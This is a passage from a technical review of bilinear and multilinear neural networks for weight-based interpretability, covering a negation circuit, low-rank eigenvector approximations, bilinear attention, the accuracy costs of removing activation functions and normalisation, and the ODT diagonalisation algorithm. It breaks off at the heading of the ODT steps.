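λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)²

where x is the input to the MLP. On tokens where the feature is active, any disagreement comes from the eigenvectors left out.

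### A circuit for "not"

The main example is a circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. In layer 4 of the TinyStories model, two output features respond to negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". After a negation, the feature that Pearce and colleagues call "not-good" raises the scores of words like "good", "safe" and "nice", and the one they call "not-bad" raises the scores of words like "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The two decoder directions are almost exactly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

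Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) looked at the not-good feature's 15 strongest interactions between input features to find what activates it. Negation features interact strongly with features that favour negative words, but neither kind interacts much with itself. So if the story so far makes a negative word likely and the current token is "not", the layer pushes towards a positive word. A feature that favours positive words interacts with negation in the opposite direction. *Bilinear Decomposition*, their web summary of the work, describes this as an AND operation between sentiment and negation.

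The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. This is nearly the pattern of the product x₁x₂, whose eigenvalues are equal and opposite. To see how it produces an AND, suppose a negative-sentiment feature has a component of 0.5 along each of the two eigenvectors, and a negation feature has components of 0.5 and −0.5. The eigenvalues below are the real ones, but the components are invented for the example:

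| Active features | Along the positive eigenvector | Along the negative eigenvector | Output of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| Negation | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Positive sentiment and negation | 0 | −1 | −0.66 |

As with x₁x₂, either feature alone has almost no effect. When both are present, they add along the positive eigenvector and cancel along the negative one. In the last row, the positive-sentiment feature points in the opposite direction to the negative-sentiment feature, so the output changes sign.

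The real input features form clusters in this plane. (The paper describes one cluster as both negative and positive sentiment in different places, but only negative fits the rest of the explanation.) The researchers also plotted two directions that don't come from an autoencoder: the difference between the output directions for "bad" and "good", and the MLP's input when the text is only "not". Both line up with the clusters, which is some evidence that the circuit isn't just an artefact of the autoencoder's dictionary. The web summary adds that an autoencoder sometimes splits one concept among several features, and that eigenvectors can partly undo this by showing what those features have in common.

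The two-eigenvector approximation has a correlation of 0.66 with the not-good feature's activation, or 0.76 when the feature is active. It tracks the feature fairly well, but the other 510 eigenvectors still matter, and a rough calculation suggests why. Interactions between different input features typically have a standard deviation of 0.004. A random 512 × 512 symmetric matrix with entries of that size would have eigenvalues up to about 0.18, much smaller in magnitude than the top two eigenvalues here, 0.62 and −0.66. But if 0.004 is also typical of the real matrix's entries, those two eigenvalues account for only about a fifth of its squared norm, and many smaller ones account for the rest. The matrix would then be low-rank in a weaker sense than one whose other eigenvalues are almost zero.

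Small interactions can also add up. Thirty active input features form 435 pairs, and each pair counts twice in the sum. If every coefficient were 1 and the interactions were independent, their total would typically be around 0.17, positive or negative.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. It shows that such a circuit can exist and that researchers can find one in the weights, but it doesn't show how common such circuits are. Pearce and colleagues also report no experiment that removes the two eigenvectors to see whether the model stops flipping sentiment.

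### A test across many features

For a less selective test, Pearce and colleagues took one MLP about two thirds of the way through each of the three models and approximated its output features. They compared each approximation with the feature's real activations, but only on tokens where the feature was active.

The average correlation was around 0.65 with a single eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. In a random sample of nine features from the larger FineWeb model, the approximation often followed the largest activations well, and the features with low correlations were generally only weakly active.

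This supports the claim that low rank is common much better than the negation circuit does. It also holds in models trained on ordinary web text, which matters because children's stories might have unusually simple structure. The researchers conclude that weight-based interpretability is viable "even for large language models", but their largest model has 335 million parameters. The test also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the eigenvectors.

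### The effect of training the autoencoder for longer

An appendix to the same paper complicates the result. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the output of one MLP in the larger FineWeb model, each for twice as long as the one before. These had dictionaries 16 times as large as the activation vector, compared with 4 times in the main experiments. The researchers then measured how well two eigenvectors approximated the features:

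| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Loss recovered measures how much of the language model's performance remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Loss recovered and reconstruction error both improved slightly, while the mean correlation more than tripled. In the less trained autoencoders, features fell into two groups, one with low correlations and one with high, and longer training moved features towards the high group. How often a feature was active had little relation to how well the eigenvectors approximated it.

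The language model was the same throughout, so its weights can't explain the change. Each feature has its own interaction matrix, computed from the layer's tensor, and some choices of features give matrices of much lower rank than others. For example, a layer might have the outputs y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₃x₄. The direction (1, 0) gives the first product, which two eigenvectors reproduce exactly. The direction (1, 1)/√2 mixes both products, and its matrix has four nonzero eigenvalues of equal size, about ±0.35. Keeping only two of them loses half the squared norm. Adding more unrelated computations to the mixture would increase the loss.

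Perhaps the early autoencoders had directions that mixed computations in this way, and further training separated them. An autoencoder's training objective doesn't reward low rank in the language model's weights, so if low rank appears anyway, the autoencoder may be finding directions that the layer computes separately. Pearce and colleagues suggest a "hidden" transition near convergence that barely shows up in the usual measures of quality.

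The experiments support the claim that the layer has low-rank interaction matrices for *some* output directions, including many that a well-trained autoencoder finds, but the result also means that calling the whole layer low-rank is too strong. Testing random output directions and repeating the whole procedure on a language model with random weights would help show how unusual these directions are. The comparison between the five autoencoders is also imperfect, because a feature's direction and the tokens on which it is active can both change during training.

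The correlation rose by 0.07 in the last doubling, less than in the earlier ones but still a sizeable gain, so it's unclear where it would level off. Even after the longest training, the mean correlation with two eigenvectors was below the 0.65 reached with one in the main test, perhaps because the dictionary was larger. Anyone who reports the rank of a model's features therefore needs to give the autoencoder's size and training time.

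*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides separate evidence that autoencoders can miss the directions an MLP uses. It studies a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. It compares a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the MLP's output, with a transcoder, which learns to predict that output from the MLP's input. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity with the known vectors 52.6% higher than the autoencoder's, and its normalised error was 3.8 times lower. The architecture was different, so these numbers don't apply to bilinear models, but the low-rank test would be worth repeating with transcoder features.

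### Where data comes back in

The eigenvectors describe how the layer responds to every input along the chosen direction u, but the choice of u still depends on data. Pearce and colleagues trained the autoencoders on about 150 million tokens, so a computation that never appears in that text may have no corresponding feature direction.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Higher-order SVD would find output directions from the weights alone, but they would be perpendicular and might not have clear meanings. Vocabulary directions do have clear meanings, but for a middle layer they capture only its direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

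The correlations also require data, because they compare the approximation with activations on real text. They apply only to the sampled text, unlike a bound on the discarded eigenvalues.

### Why correlation on active tokens falls short

Correlation ignores scale, so an approximation that always gives half the right value has a correlation of 1. Even after the best rescaling, a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, and one of 0.65 leaves 58%.

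The restriction to active tokens also leaves out most of the text. In the TinyStories model, 30 of 2,048 features are active at a time, so an average feature is active on about 1.5% of tokens. Pearce and colleagues chose these tokens because large activations are more meaningful, and they say correlations are generally lower for inactive features, where noise dominates. But an approximation that is accurate on active tokens could still produce large values on tokens where the feature should be off, and this would not lower its score on the test.

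The autoencoder keeps only the 30 largest scores, so a feature with a positive score can still be inactive if 30 others score higher. The feature's own two eigenvectors can't predict this. A fuller test would approximate all the features at once, see which ones the autoencoder keeps, and put the result back into the language model to measure the change in its predictions.

Even that would explain only the part of one layer's MLP output that the autoencoder reconstructs. In the negation circuit, the analysis takes the input features as given, so it doesn't explain how earlier layers detect that a negative word is likely to follow, or what later layers do with the reversed sentiment.

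### Later work on circuits

Progress on finding whole circuits in bilinear language models has been slow. In August 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* still cited Pearce and colleagues' work as its example of finding circuits from a bilinear layer's tensor. The negation circuit still appears to be the most detailed one published.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have since extended weight-based analysis across layers. They trained a two-layer transformer on The Pile, a large collection of varied text, with no MLPs and with multiplicative attention instead of the usual softmax attention. They saved 101 checkpoints and compared the functions their weights compute. The comparison showed distinct stages separated by sharp transitions, while existing measures mostly distinguished only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

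This can show when the model's function changed, but doesn't identify the circuit responsible. The researchers say their experiments give stronger evidence that changes can be detected than that they can be traced to particular components. They propose comparing individual paths through a model as a next step. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Logan Riggs, 2026) mentions ongoing work on circuits in tensor networks, but gives no results from it.

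Work on ordinary language models suggests that weights alone will reveal only some of the connections between features in different layers. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares connections read from the weights with a circuit traced on the prompt "The team completed all". Some strong connections appear in both, but the traced circuit also contains connections that depend on the preceding words. For one feature in layer 20, the tokens with the strongest weights were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which have nothing to do with when it activates. The feature mainly responds to another feature in layer 18, and the weight between them is extremely strong, but looking only at direct connections to tokens would have missed this.

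The weights might be hard to read even if we knew all the right features. According to a 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's venue for interpretability research, a model would still have to write and read those features through a space with fewer dimensions. The TinyStories model has 2,048 dictionary features in 512 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. Many pairs will have a nonzero interaction simply because their directions overlap, whether or not the model uses it. Bilinear layers make these interactions explicit but don't show which ones are useful.

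Another approach is to make the connections sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, then pruned them to isolate the circuit for each of several simple tasks. The circuits often contained recognisable concepts joined by a few understandable connections. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability. Bilinear models have reached a few hundred million parameters, but much less of their computation has been explained.

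## Building whole networks from multilinear parts, and the cost in accuracy

The larger language models that Pearce and colleagues studied are only partly multilinear. Their MLPs are bilinear, but the attention between them still uses a softmax. We can therefore take apart one MLP at a time, but we can't combine the layers into a single tensor without replacing the softmax and every other operation that goes beyond sums and products. Each replacement might make the model worse.

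### Which parts of a transformer have to change

Most of a transformer already consists of suitable operations:

| Part | What it does | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Looks up a vector for each token | None |
| Residual stream | Adds each layer's output to its input | None, if the input includes a constant 1 |
| Rotary position encoding | Rotates vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position | None |
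| MLP | Applies an activation function | Use a bilinear layer |
| Attention | Applies a softmax to scores between tokens | Multiply two sets of scores instead |
| Normalisation | Divides a vector by its own size | No exact substitute works as well |
| Unembedding | Turns the last vector into a score for each token | None |

The residual stream needs the constant because it carries both x and the bilinear layer's output, which is quadratic in x. With a 1 in the input, x can be written as the product 1·x, so the sum is a single quadratic function. The softmax that turns the final scores into probabilities can stay because no layer comes after it.

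### Attention as a product of two patterns

An attention head applies three linear maps to each token's vector to compute a query q, a key k and a value v. It scores how relevant token j is to token i by taking the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ. The softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and neither operation is polynomial.

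Bilinear attention, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define it, gives each head a second set of queries and keys, q′ and k′, and multiplies the two scores:

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

The head's output for token i is the sum of aᵢⱼvⱼ over the tokens j that it can attend to. Each term multiplies two queries, two keys and a value, all linear in the input, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5. A bilinear MLP doubles the degree, so a block with an attention layer and an MLP can multiply it by 10, and twelve blocks can reach degree 10¹².

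A simpler variant uses the same queries and keys twice, which squares each score, so the result can't be negative. A bilinear head multiplies two different scores, and their product can be negative, so the head can subtract a token's value as well as add it.

Softmax is better than squaring at singling out one token. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1. Softmax weights them 2.7 to 1, and squaring weights them 4 to 1. If the scores grow to 10 and 5, the softmax ratio rises to 148 to 1, but the squared ratio is still 4 to 1. Logan Riggs compared the two kinds of attention in 2026 and found that bilinear patterns are denser, meaning they spread weight over more tokens. Riggs considers this an advantage for learning board games such as chess and Othello, and expects tensor and standard models to differ more in their attention than in their MLPs.

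### When the cost grows linearly with length

Softmax attention needs a score for every pair of tokens. With n tokens and queries of length d (the head dimension), that takes about n²d multiplications, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Bilinear attention offers a way around this because a product of two dot products is also a single dot product of longer vectors:

(q·k)(q′·k′) = Σₐ Σ_b (qₐq′_b)(kₐk′_b)

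For example, let q = (1, 2), q′ = (3, 1), k = (2, 1) and k′ = (1, 1). Both dot products are 4, so the score is 16. Multiplying every entry of q by every entry of q′ gives (3, 1, 6, 2), and doing the same for the keys gives (2, 2, 1, 1). Their dot product is 6 + 2 + 6 + 2, which is again 16.

If we write Q for the long query and K for the long key, the output for token i is

Σⱼ (Qᵢ·Kⱼ)vⱼ = Qᵢᵀ(Σⱼ Kⱼvⱼᵀ)

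The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so a language model can keep it as a running total and add one term for each new token. The total is a d² × d matrix, so each token takes about d³ multiplications and a text of n tokens takes about nd³.

The linear form needs fewer multiplications than the pairwise form's n²d only if n is greater than d². With a head dimension of 128, the threshold is 16,384 tokens. (Riggs derives the same condition but mistakenly gives the threshold as 1,600 in one example.) At a million tokens, the linear form needs about 61 times fewer multiplications, but at 1,000 tokens it needs about 16 times as many. A program can use the pairwise form for short texts. The linear form's running total also stores about 2.1 million numbers per head, however short the text is. Softmax attention stores a key and a value for each token, which is 256 numbers per head, so it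 needs less memory below 8,192 tokens.

The same algebra limits what a head can express. The n × n table of scores is the product of an n × d² matrix and a d² × n matrix, so its rank is at most d². Softmax attention has no such limit. Suppose each token in a long text has exactly one match elsewhere, and the head should put weight only on that match. The table then needs rank n, which bilinear attention can't provide once n exceeds d². Hiding later tokens, as language models do, can raise the rank of the whole table, but the limit still holds for any block that compares late tokens with early ones.

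For a head dimension of 128, the rank limit starts to matter at 16,384 tokens, the same length at which the linear form starts to save computation. Bilinear attention is therefore less expressive than softmax on the texts that are long enough for the linear form to save computation.

### Why normalisation is the awkward part

A bilinear layer squares any change in the scale of its input, so if the input grows by 10%, the output grows by 21%. After three layers, the same 10% increase multiplies the output by 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, and after six by 1.1⁶⁴, or about 446. Deep networks of this kind are therefore hard to train unless something keeps the activations at a steady size.

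Transformers usually normalize vectors with RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, or with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector, about (0.85, 1.13). No polynomial can do that, because a polynomial whose value doesn't change when its input doubles must be constant.

Normalization matters little for a single bilinear layer without biases. The layer computes xᵀQx divided by a positive number, so the eigenvectors of Q still contribute in the same proportions. But the layer then adds its output to the residual stream, which hasn't been divided by that number. Their relative weight in the sum depends on the size of x, and later layers multiply the sum by itself, so the whole network no longer has one fixed set of coefficients.

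Dooms and colleagues avoid this in their image classifiers by dividing by an average over a batch of training images instead of by each vector's own size. After training, the average is a fixed number that they can absorb into the neighbouring weights, which makes the network an exact polynomial. If the average is 5, for example, they divide a weight matrix by 5. But a batch average corrects only the typical size. An input twice as large as usual stays twice as large, and three bilinear layers without biases would turn that factor of 2 into 256.

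Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, measured how much accuracy deeper image classifiers lose after a similar change. They replaced LayerNorm with fixed averages, so that the trained network uses only additions and multiplications. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.3% in a small convolutional model and from 83.9% to 82.7% in a larger one. It fell from 80.9% to 78.0% in a small model with attention, where they also had to replace a division inside the attention.

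In their two-layer language model, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalise only once, just before the unembedding. They divide every vector in the text by the root mean square of the first token's vector. The first token can't attend to any others, so this number depends on that token alone. Dividing by it makes the predicted probabilities more or less spread out but doesn't change their order. It also doesn't control how much the vectors grow between layers. A two-layer model may not need that control, but a twenty-layer model probably would. The researchers don't compare the accuracy of their 2.9-million-parameter model with that of a softmax model.

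Riggs keeps RMSNorm and also normalises the queries and keys, accepting that a small part of the model isn't a tensor network. Riggs argues that RMSNorm can be treated as one, but hadn't yet published the construction when reporting the results. At least for a bilinear layer without biases, the normalised output is a ratio of two quadratic functions, each with its own matrix. Researchers have removed normalisation from ordinary models by further training, but Riggs warns that this may not work for layers that multiply two branches, because their outputs can grow much faster.

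The language models compared below all keep some operation that isn't multilinear, so none of the comparisons measures how much accuracy a strictly multilinear language model would lose.

### Language models with bilinear MLPs

The oldest evidence comes from Noam Shazeer's 2020 paper *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, in which he trained transformers with different kinds of MLP to fill in missing stretches of text. The bilinear version predicted the text better than the ReLU version and the original GLU, and slightly worse than SwiGLU, the gated layer that many current models use. After fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the bilinear model averaged 73.81 and the GLU model 73.95. Their scores on individual tasks differed much more, with the bilinear model 5 points more accurate on one and nearly 9 points less accurate on another. Shazeer had no explanation for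 why gated layers work.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) retested many such changes in models with 223 million parameters. The ordinary transformer finished with a loss of 1.865, compared with 1.834 for the GLU and 1.807 for GEGLU, a variant whose gate function is a smoothed ReLU instead of a sigmoid. Both variants keep a gate function, so the result supports multiplying two branches in general but is weaker evidence about leaving the gate function out.

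Pearce and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on children's stories, using bilinear layers, SwiGLU or ReGLU (a GLU with a ReLU as its gate). They compared the models after the same number of passes through the data and again after the same training time:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with equal data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
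| Loss with equal time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The gap of 0.016 between bilinear and SwiGLU means the bilinear model gives the correct token about 1.6% less probability on average (geometric mean). SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. But bilinear layers run slightly faster because they skip the gate function, so the gap almost disappears with equal training time.

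The researchers report that these results held at every size they tried. They add that more efficient code could change the comparison by time. The comparison by data is therefore a more reliable measure of what the gate function contributes, which was little in these experiments.

### Replacing the attention as well

Riggs tested both changes together by training four models on web text, each with roughly 500 million parameters. The models covered every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs recorded how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Changing the MLP made almost no difference to this amount, and changing the attention increased it slightly. The tensor variant needed about 4% more data.

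Several things make the 4% figure uncertain. Each combination had only one model, so we don't know how much the result would vary between runs. Bilinear attention also added about 10% to the parameter count, because it has twice as many query and key matrices. The 4% is measured in batches of data, not time. Riggs treated the two kinds of attention as equally fast per step, though softmax attention ran much faster because it had a highly optimised GPU program and bilinear attention didn't.

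At around the size of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the tensor variants did much worse. Riggs suspects this is because other people had already tuned the training code for softmax attention at exactly that size, rather than because the variants improve with scale. A second result also suggests that the code put new methods at a disadvantage. Riggs tried differential attention, a published method reported to need about 36% fewer training tokens, and it did about 100% worse than the baseline. Riggs couldn't tell whether the cause was scale, settings or a bug.

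Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention, and has since described tensor transformers as "conservatively 90% as efficient" as normal ones. Both figures are judgements by someone who works on the method, based on a handful of runs that cost about $500 in total. A proper comparison would require separately tuned models at several sizes, to see whether the gap grows or shrinks.

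How much inefficiency is acceptable depends on what the models are for. Riggs doubts that anyone would build a leading general-purpose model this way if it scaled, say, 50% worse. But a smaller model for a single task where failures have serious consequences could be worth a higher training cost if researchers understood it well enough to trust it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that multilinear models would be useful for testing interpretability methods even if they never matched standard ones. Both arguments depend on the models being easier to understand in practice, and Riggs hasn't yet managed to interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small.

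### Converting a model that already exists

Training from scratch is expensive, so Pearce and colleagues also tried removing the gate from a finished model. SwiGLU passes one branch through the swish function:

swish(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

The number β controls how sharply the function bends. Many current models use β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so swish is just z/2, and the layer is bilinear apart from a factor of two that the weights can absorb. Lowering β gradually turns one kind of layer into the other:

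| β | swish(2) | swish(−2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | −0.54 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both outputs fall by 0.76 as β goes from 1 to 0. The relative change is much larger for the negative number, which the gate nearly blocks at β = 1 and lets through at half its size at β = 0. The conversion needs further training because the rest of the network has to adjust to these changes.

The researchers used TinyLlama-1.1B, which had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same text without changing β, because the text differed from TinyLlama's original training data and this alone could affect the loss.

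The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than the second copy's, which corresponds to roughly 5% less probability for the correct token. The gap was still closing when training stopped. The conversion used one GPU, one schedule and about 0.013% as much text as the original training, so a longer run or a better schedule would probably narrow the gap further. We can't tell from this run whether it would close completely.

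The conversion changed only the MLPs, so the model still has softmax attention and normalisation. Pearce and colleagues report no eigenvector analysis of the converted weights. They found low-rank structure in their other language models, but those layers were bilinear throughout training, and a model trained with a gate may have organised its weights differently. It would be worth checking whether the converted weights are also low-rank, because conversion is the most plausible way to get bilinear versions of large models.

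TinyLlama appears to be the largest language model in which anyone has tested bilinear MLPs. Riggs's models, at about 500 million parameters, appear to be the largest with bilinear attention. Leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and how much accuracy they would lose with bilinear MLPs or attention is unknown.

### Image classifiers without activation functions

Tests on images have a longer history, partly because of cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but the standard schemes support only addition and multiplication. A network without activation functions is much easier to run on encrypted data, so researchers had a reason unrelated to interpretability to build accurate ones.

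Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Operator Networks*, introduced a design called MONet. Its basic layer computes

Y = C[(AX) ⊙ (BDX) + AX]

This is a bilinear layer with two changes. The extra AX keeps a linear term, and the matrix D projects the input of one branch to fewer dimensions before B expands it again. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, a MONet with 10 million parameters reached 77.0% accuracy and one with 33 million reached 81.3%. The best earlier network without activation functions reached 70.2%. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with ReLUs and 25 million parameters, reached 77.2%.

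The squeezed branch directly tests how much rank such a layer needs. In a smaller experiment with 100 ImageNet categories, Cheng and colleagues reduced this branch to a sixteenth of its width. This cut the number of parameters from 53 million to 22 million, while accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 82.3%. These layers can therefore be low-rank with little loss of accuracy, but here the architecture imposes the low rank, which is different from finding it in weights that were free to use every direction.

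MONet still uses LayerNorm, so it isn't strictly multilinear despite its name. Wang and colleagues report that a version of the smaller model using batch statistics instead of LayerNorm scored 77.7%, slightly better than the original, so removing LayerNorm doesn't always reduce accuracy.

Wang and colleagues' own models, called PolyNeXt, are more accurate. They replace the activation functions in MLPs and convolutions with products, and the exponential in attention with a fourth power. These are the ImageNet accuracies next to those of the closest ordinary models:

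| Parameters | Convolutional: PolyNeXt | Ordinary | With attention: PolyNeXt | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 26 million | 83.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| about 40 million | 84.7% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| about 57 million | 84.9% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |

PolyNeXt also differs from the ordinary models in depth and in its connections between layers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of removing activation functions. In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues put their convolution and attention modules into one of the ordinary models and kept its training settings. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. In PolyNeXt itself, adding activation functions back lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1 point, and replacing the products with sums lowered it by 22.3 points.

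This is good evidence that image classifiers of this size don't need activation functions. But PolyNeXt's lead shrinks as the models grow, and for the models with attention it is gone at 57 million parameters. These versions also keep LayerNorm, and the attention still divides by a sum, so a strictly polynomial model would lose more accuracy by removing those too.

Wang and colleagues think that earlier polynomial networks fell behind because they were hard to train, not because they couldn't express the right functions. Their remedy includes multiplying each layer's output by a learned number between 0 and 1 before adding it to the residual stream. This number is the same for every input, so it can be folded into the weights and the network is still a polynomial. When they used a common alternative whose multipliers start at 1, accuracy fell by 12.8 points. Even with the remedy, the models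 need small batches and carefully chosen starting values, and they run more slowly than ordinary models of the same size.

### When data are scarce

Needing 6% more data is a minor problem when data are plentiful. Dooms and colleagues point out that the gap in accuracy is harder to close when data are limited, because the only option is to train on the same examples again. They found that ReLU networks kept improving with more passes over the data, while χ-nets sometimes didn't. The χ-nets were also 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at classifying photographs of house numbers.

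Cheng and colleagues, however, found that MONet matched or beat ResNet-18, a small convolutional network with ReLUs, on several smaller image datasets. MONet scored 95.0% against ResNet-18's 87.8% on photographs of flowers, and 97.6% against 97.3% on the same house-number dataset.

The two groups used very different architectures, so multiplication itself may not be the cause of the weakness. One possible cause is overfitting. Wang and colleagues found that their polynomial networks needed stronger regularisation (measures that discourage a model from memorising its training data) than ordinary networks. Dooms and colleagues used little regularisation beyond random noise on the images and a penalty on large weights. Training χ-nets with several levels of regularisation on datasets of several sizes would help show whether overfitting is the cause.

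### Another way to trade capability for readable weights

Gao and colleagues trained transformers with sparse weights and left the nonlinearity unchanged, whereas bilinear models change the nonlinearity and leave the weights dense. The circuits they isolated by pruning were on average about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model depends on it.

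*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The comparison covers a model trained on code, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

By these measures, weight-sparse models are better for explaining whole tasks, since the negation circuit in the bilinear model covers only one step in one layer. But they also appear to lose more capability. Bilinear layers are a few percent less efficient, while weight-sparse models have been hard to scale up without becoming less readable. Bilinear layers also allow exact statements about all possible inputs, whereas a sparse circuit comes from pruning on examples of a task and may not describe what the model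 does on other inputs.

Both groups have looked for a way to apply their methods to existing models. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations, so that the sparse model might help explain the dense one. The TinyLlama conversion instead changes the model itself, so findings from the converted weights might not hold for the original.

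## Diagonalising a deep network with the ODT algorithm

An interaction matrix shows what one bilinear layer does with its inputs. In a deeper network, the importance of a direction also depends on the layers after it. For example, a strong output of layer one has no effect if layer two multiplies it by zero. The workshop method of Pearce and colleagues followed directions backwards through the layers, but each step multiplied the number of eigenvectors. Dooms and colleagues propose ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), an algorithm that gives one list of directions for each bond, ranked using the whole network. They apply it to their χ-nets.

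### Polynomials of degree 2ᴸ

A χ-net has a linear embedding, then L bilinear layers, then a linear unembedding that turns the last layer's output into class scores. Each bilinear layer doubles the polynomial degree and the linear maps don't change it, so the class scores are polynomials of degree 2ᴸ in the input.

Without a constant input, every term in an L-layer network has degree exactly 2ᴸ. A three-layer network could compute x₁⁸ or x₁³x₂⁵, but not x₁x₂ or x₁. Dooms and colleagues expect this to hurt generalisation, because real problems often depend on terms of lower degree. They therefore append a constant 1 to the input, which lets the three-layer network express x₁x₂ as x₁·x₂·1⁶. An L-layer network can then contain terms of every degree from 0 to 2ᴸ.

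Later layers also need the constant, which a layer can pass on by computing 1·1. A layer whose interaction matrices use only the constant's row and column is linear, so a deep χ-net doesn't have to use high-degree terms. ODT treats the constant like any other coordinate.

### Unfolding the stack into a tree

The only nonlinear step in a χ-net is copying. A bilinear layer takes two copies of its input h and multiplies entries of one by entries of the other. Once we have all the products, each output is just a weighted sum of them. Copying itself can't be linear, because doubling h quadruples every product. (Dooms and colleagues took inspiration from the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, according to which no linear operation can copy an arbitrary state.)

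Normally, the network runs layer one once and copies the result for layer two. We could also run layer one twice, on two copies of the input, and get the same answer. Doing this at every layer moves all the copying down to the input. For three layers, what remains is a tree:

```
                     output
                       |
                       f3
                /             \
            f2                   f2
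          /    \               /    \
       f1        f1         f1        f1
      /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
     x    x    x    x     x    x    x    x
```

The unembedding sits between f3 and the output, and a copy of the embedding sits between each x and the f1 above it. The output is linear in each of the eight copies of x separately. We could feed eight different vectors into the tree, which the original stack doesn't allow. No program has to build the tree, but thinking of the network this way lets us use the theory of tree tensor networks.

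Numerical analysts mostly work with trees in which each leaf has its own variable and every tensor is different. Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil (2018), in *Learning with tree-based tensor formats*, interpret such trees as deep networks with multilinear activation functions. With four variables, a balanced tree might combine x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, then combine the results. A poor choice of pairs can require much larger bonds, so Grelier and colleagues use a random search to find a good one. A χ-net doesn't have this problem because every leaf receives the whole input. But all copies of a layer share the same weights, so any change to one copy applies to the others. *Deep Tree Tensor Networks* (2025) describes another architecture without activation functions, whose stacked modules unfold into a tree.

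### Why a layer's own singular values mislead

A bond carries the output of one layer to the next. If we multiply the first layer's output by any invertible matrix M and each input of the next layer by M⁻¹, the two matrices cancel, so the network computes the same function with different weights. For layers of the form P(Wx ⊙ Vx), this replaces P in the first layer with MP, and W and V in the next layer with WM⁻¹ and VM⁻¹.

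Physicists call this gauge freedom. For a bond of size 256, M has 256² = 65,536 entries, which can take any values that keep M invertible. Eigel, Miranda and colleagues (2025) correct for the same freedom in *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains*. They subtract r² for each bond of size r when they count the independent parameters of a tensor train.

A small two-layer network shows why the freedom matters:

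h₁ = x₁², h₂ = x₂²
y = h₁² + 0.1·h₂²

Layer one, flattened into a matrix, has the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so its singular values are both 1. The layer's own SVD ranks h₁ and h₂ equally, although layer two gives h₂² only a tenth of the weight it gives h₁².

Now make h₂ ten times larger and correct for it in layer two:

h₁ = x₁², h₂ = 10x₂²
y = h₁² + 0.001·h₂²

The network still computes x₁⁴ + 0.1x₂⁴. But the singular values of layer one are now 10 and 1, and h₂ ranks first. Dividing h₂ by ten instead would put it last. Rescaling can give the two singular values any ratio without changing the function, so we can't use the ratio to judge which direction matters more.

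Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the freedom is a problem only for someone analysing individual layers. The output, the norm and everything else computed from the whole tensor stay the same whatever M is. ODT therefore splits the whole tensor in two at a bond and ranks the directions there by the singular values of that split.

### ODT step by step

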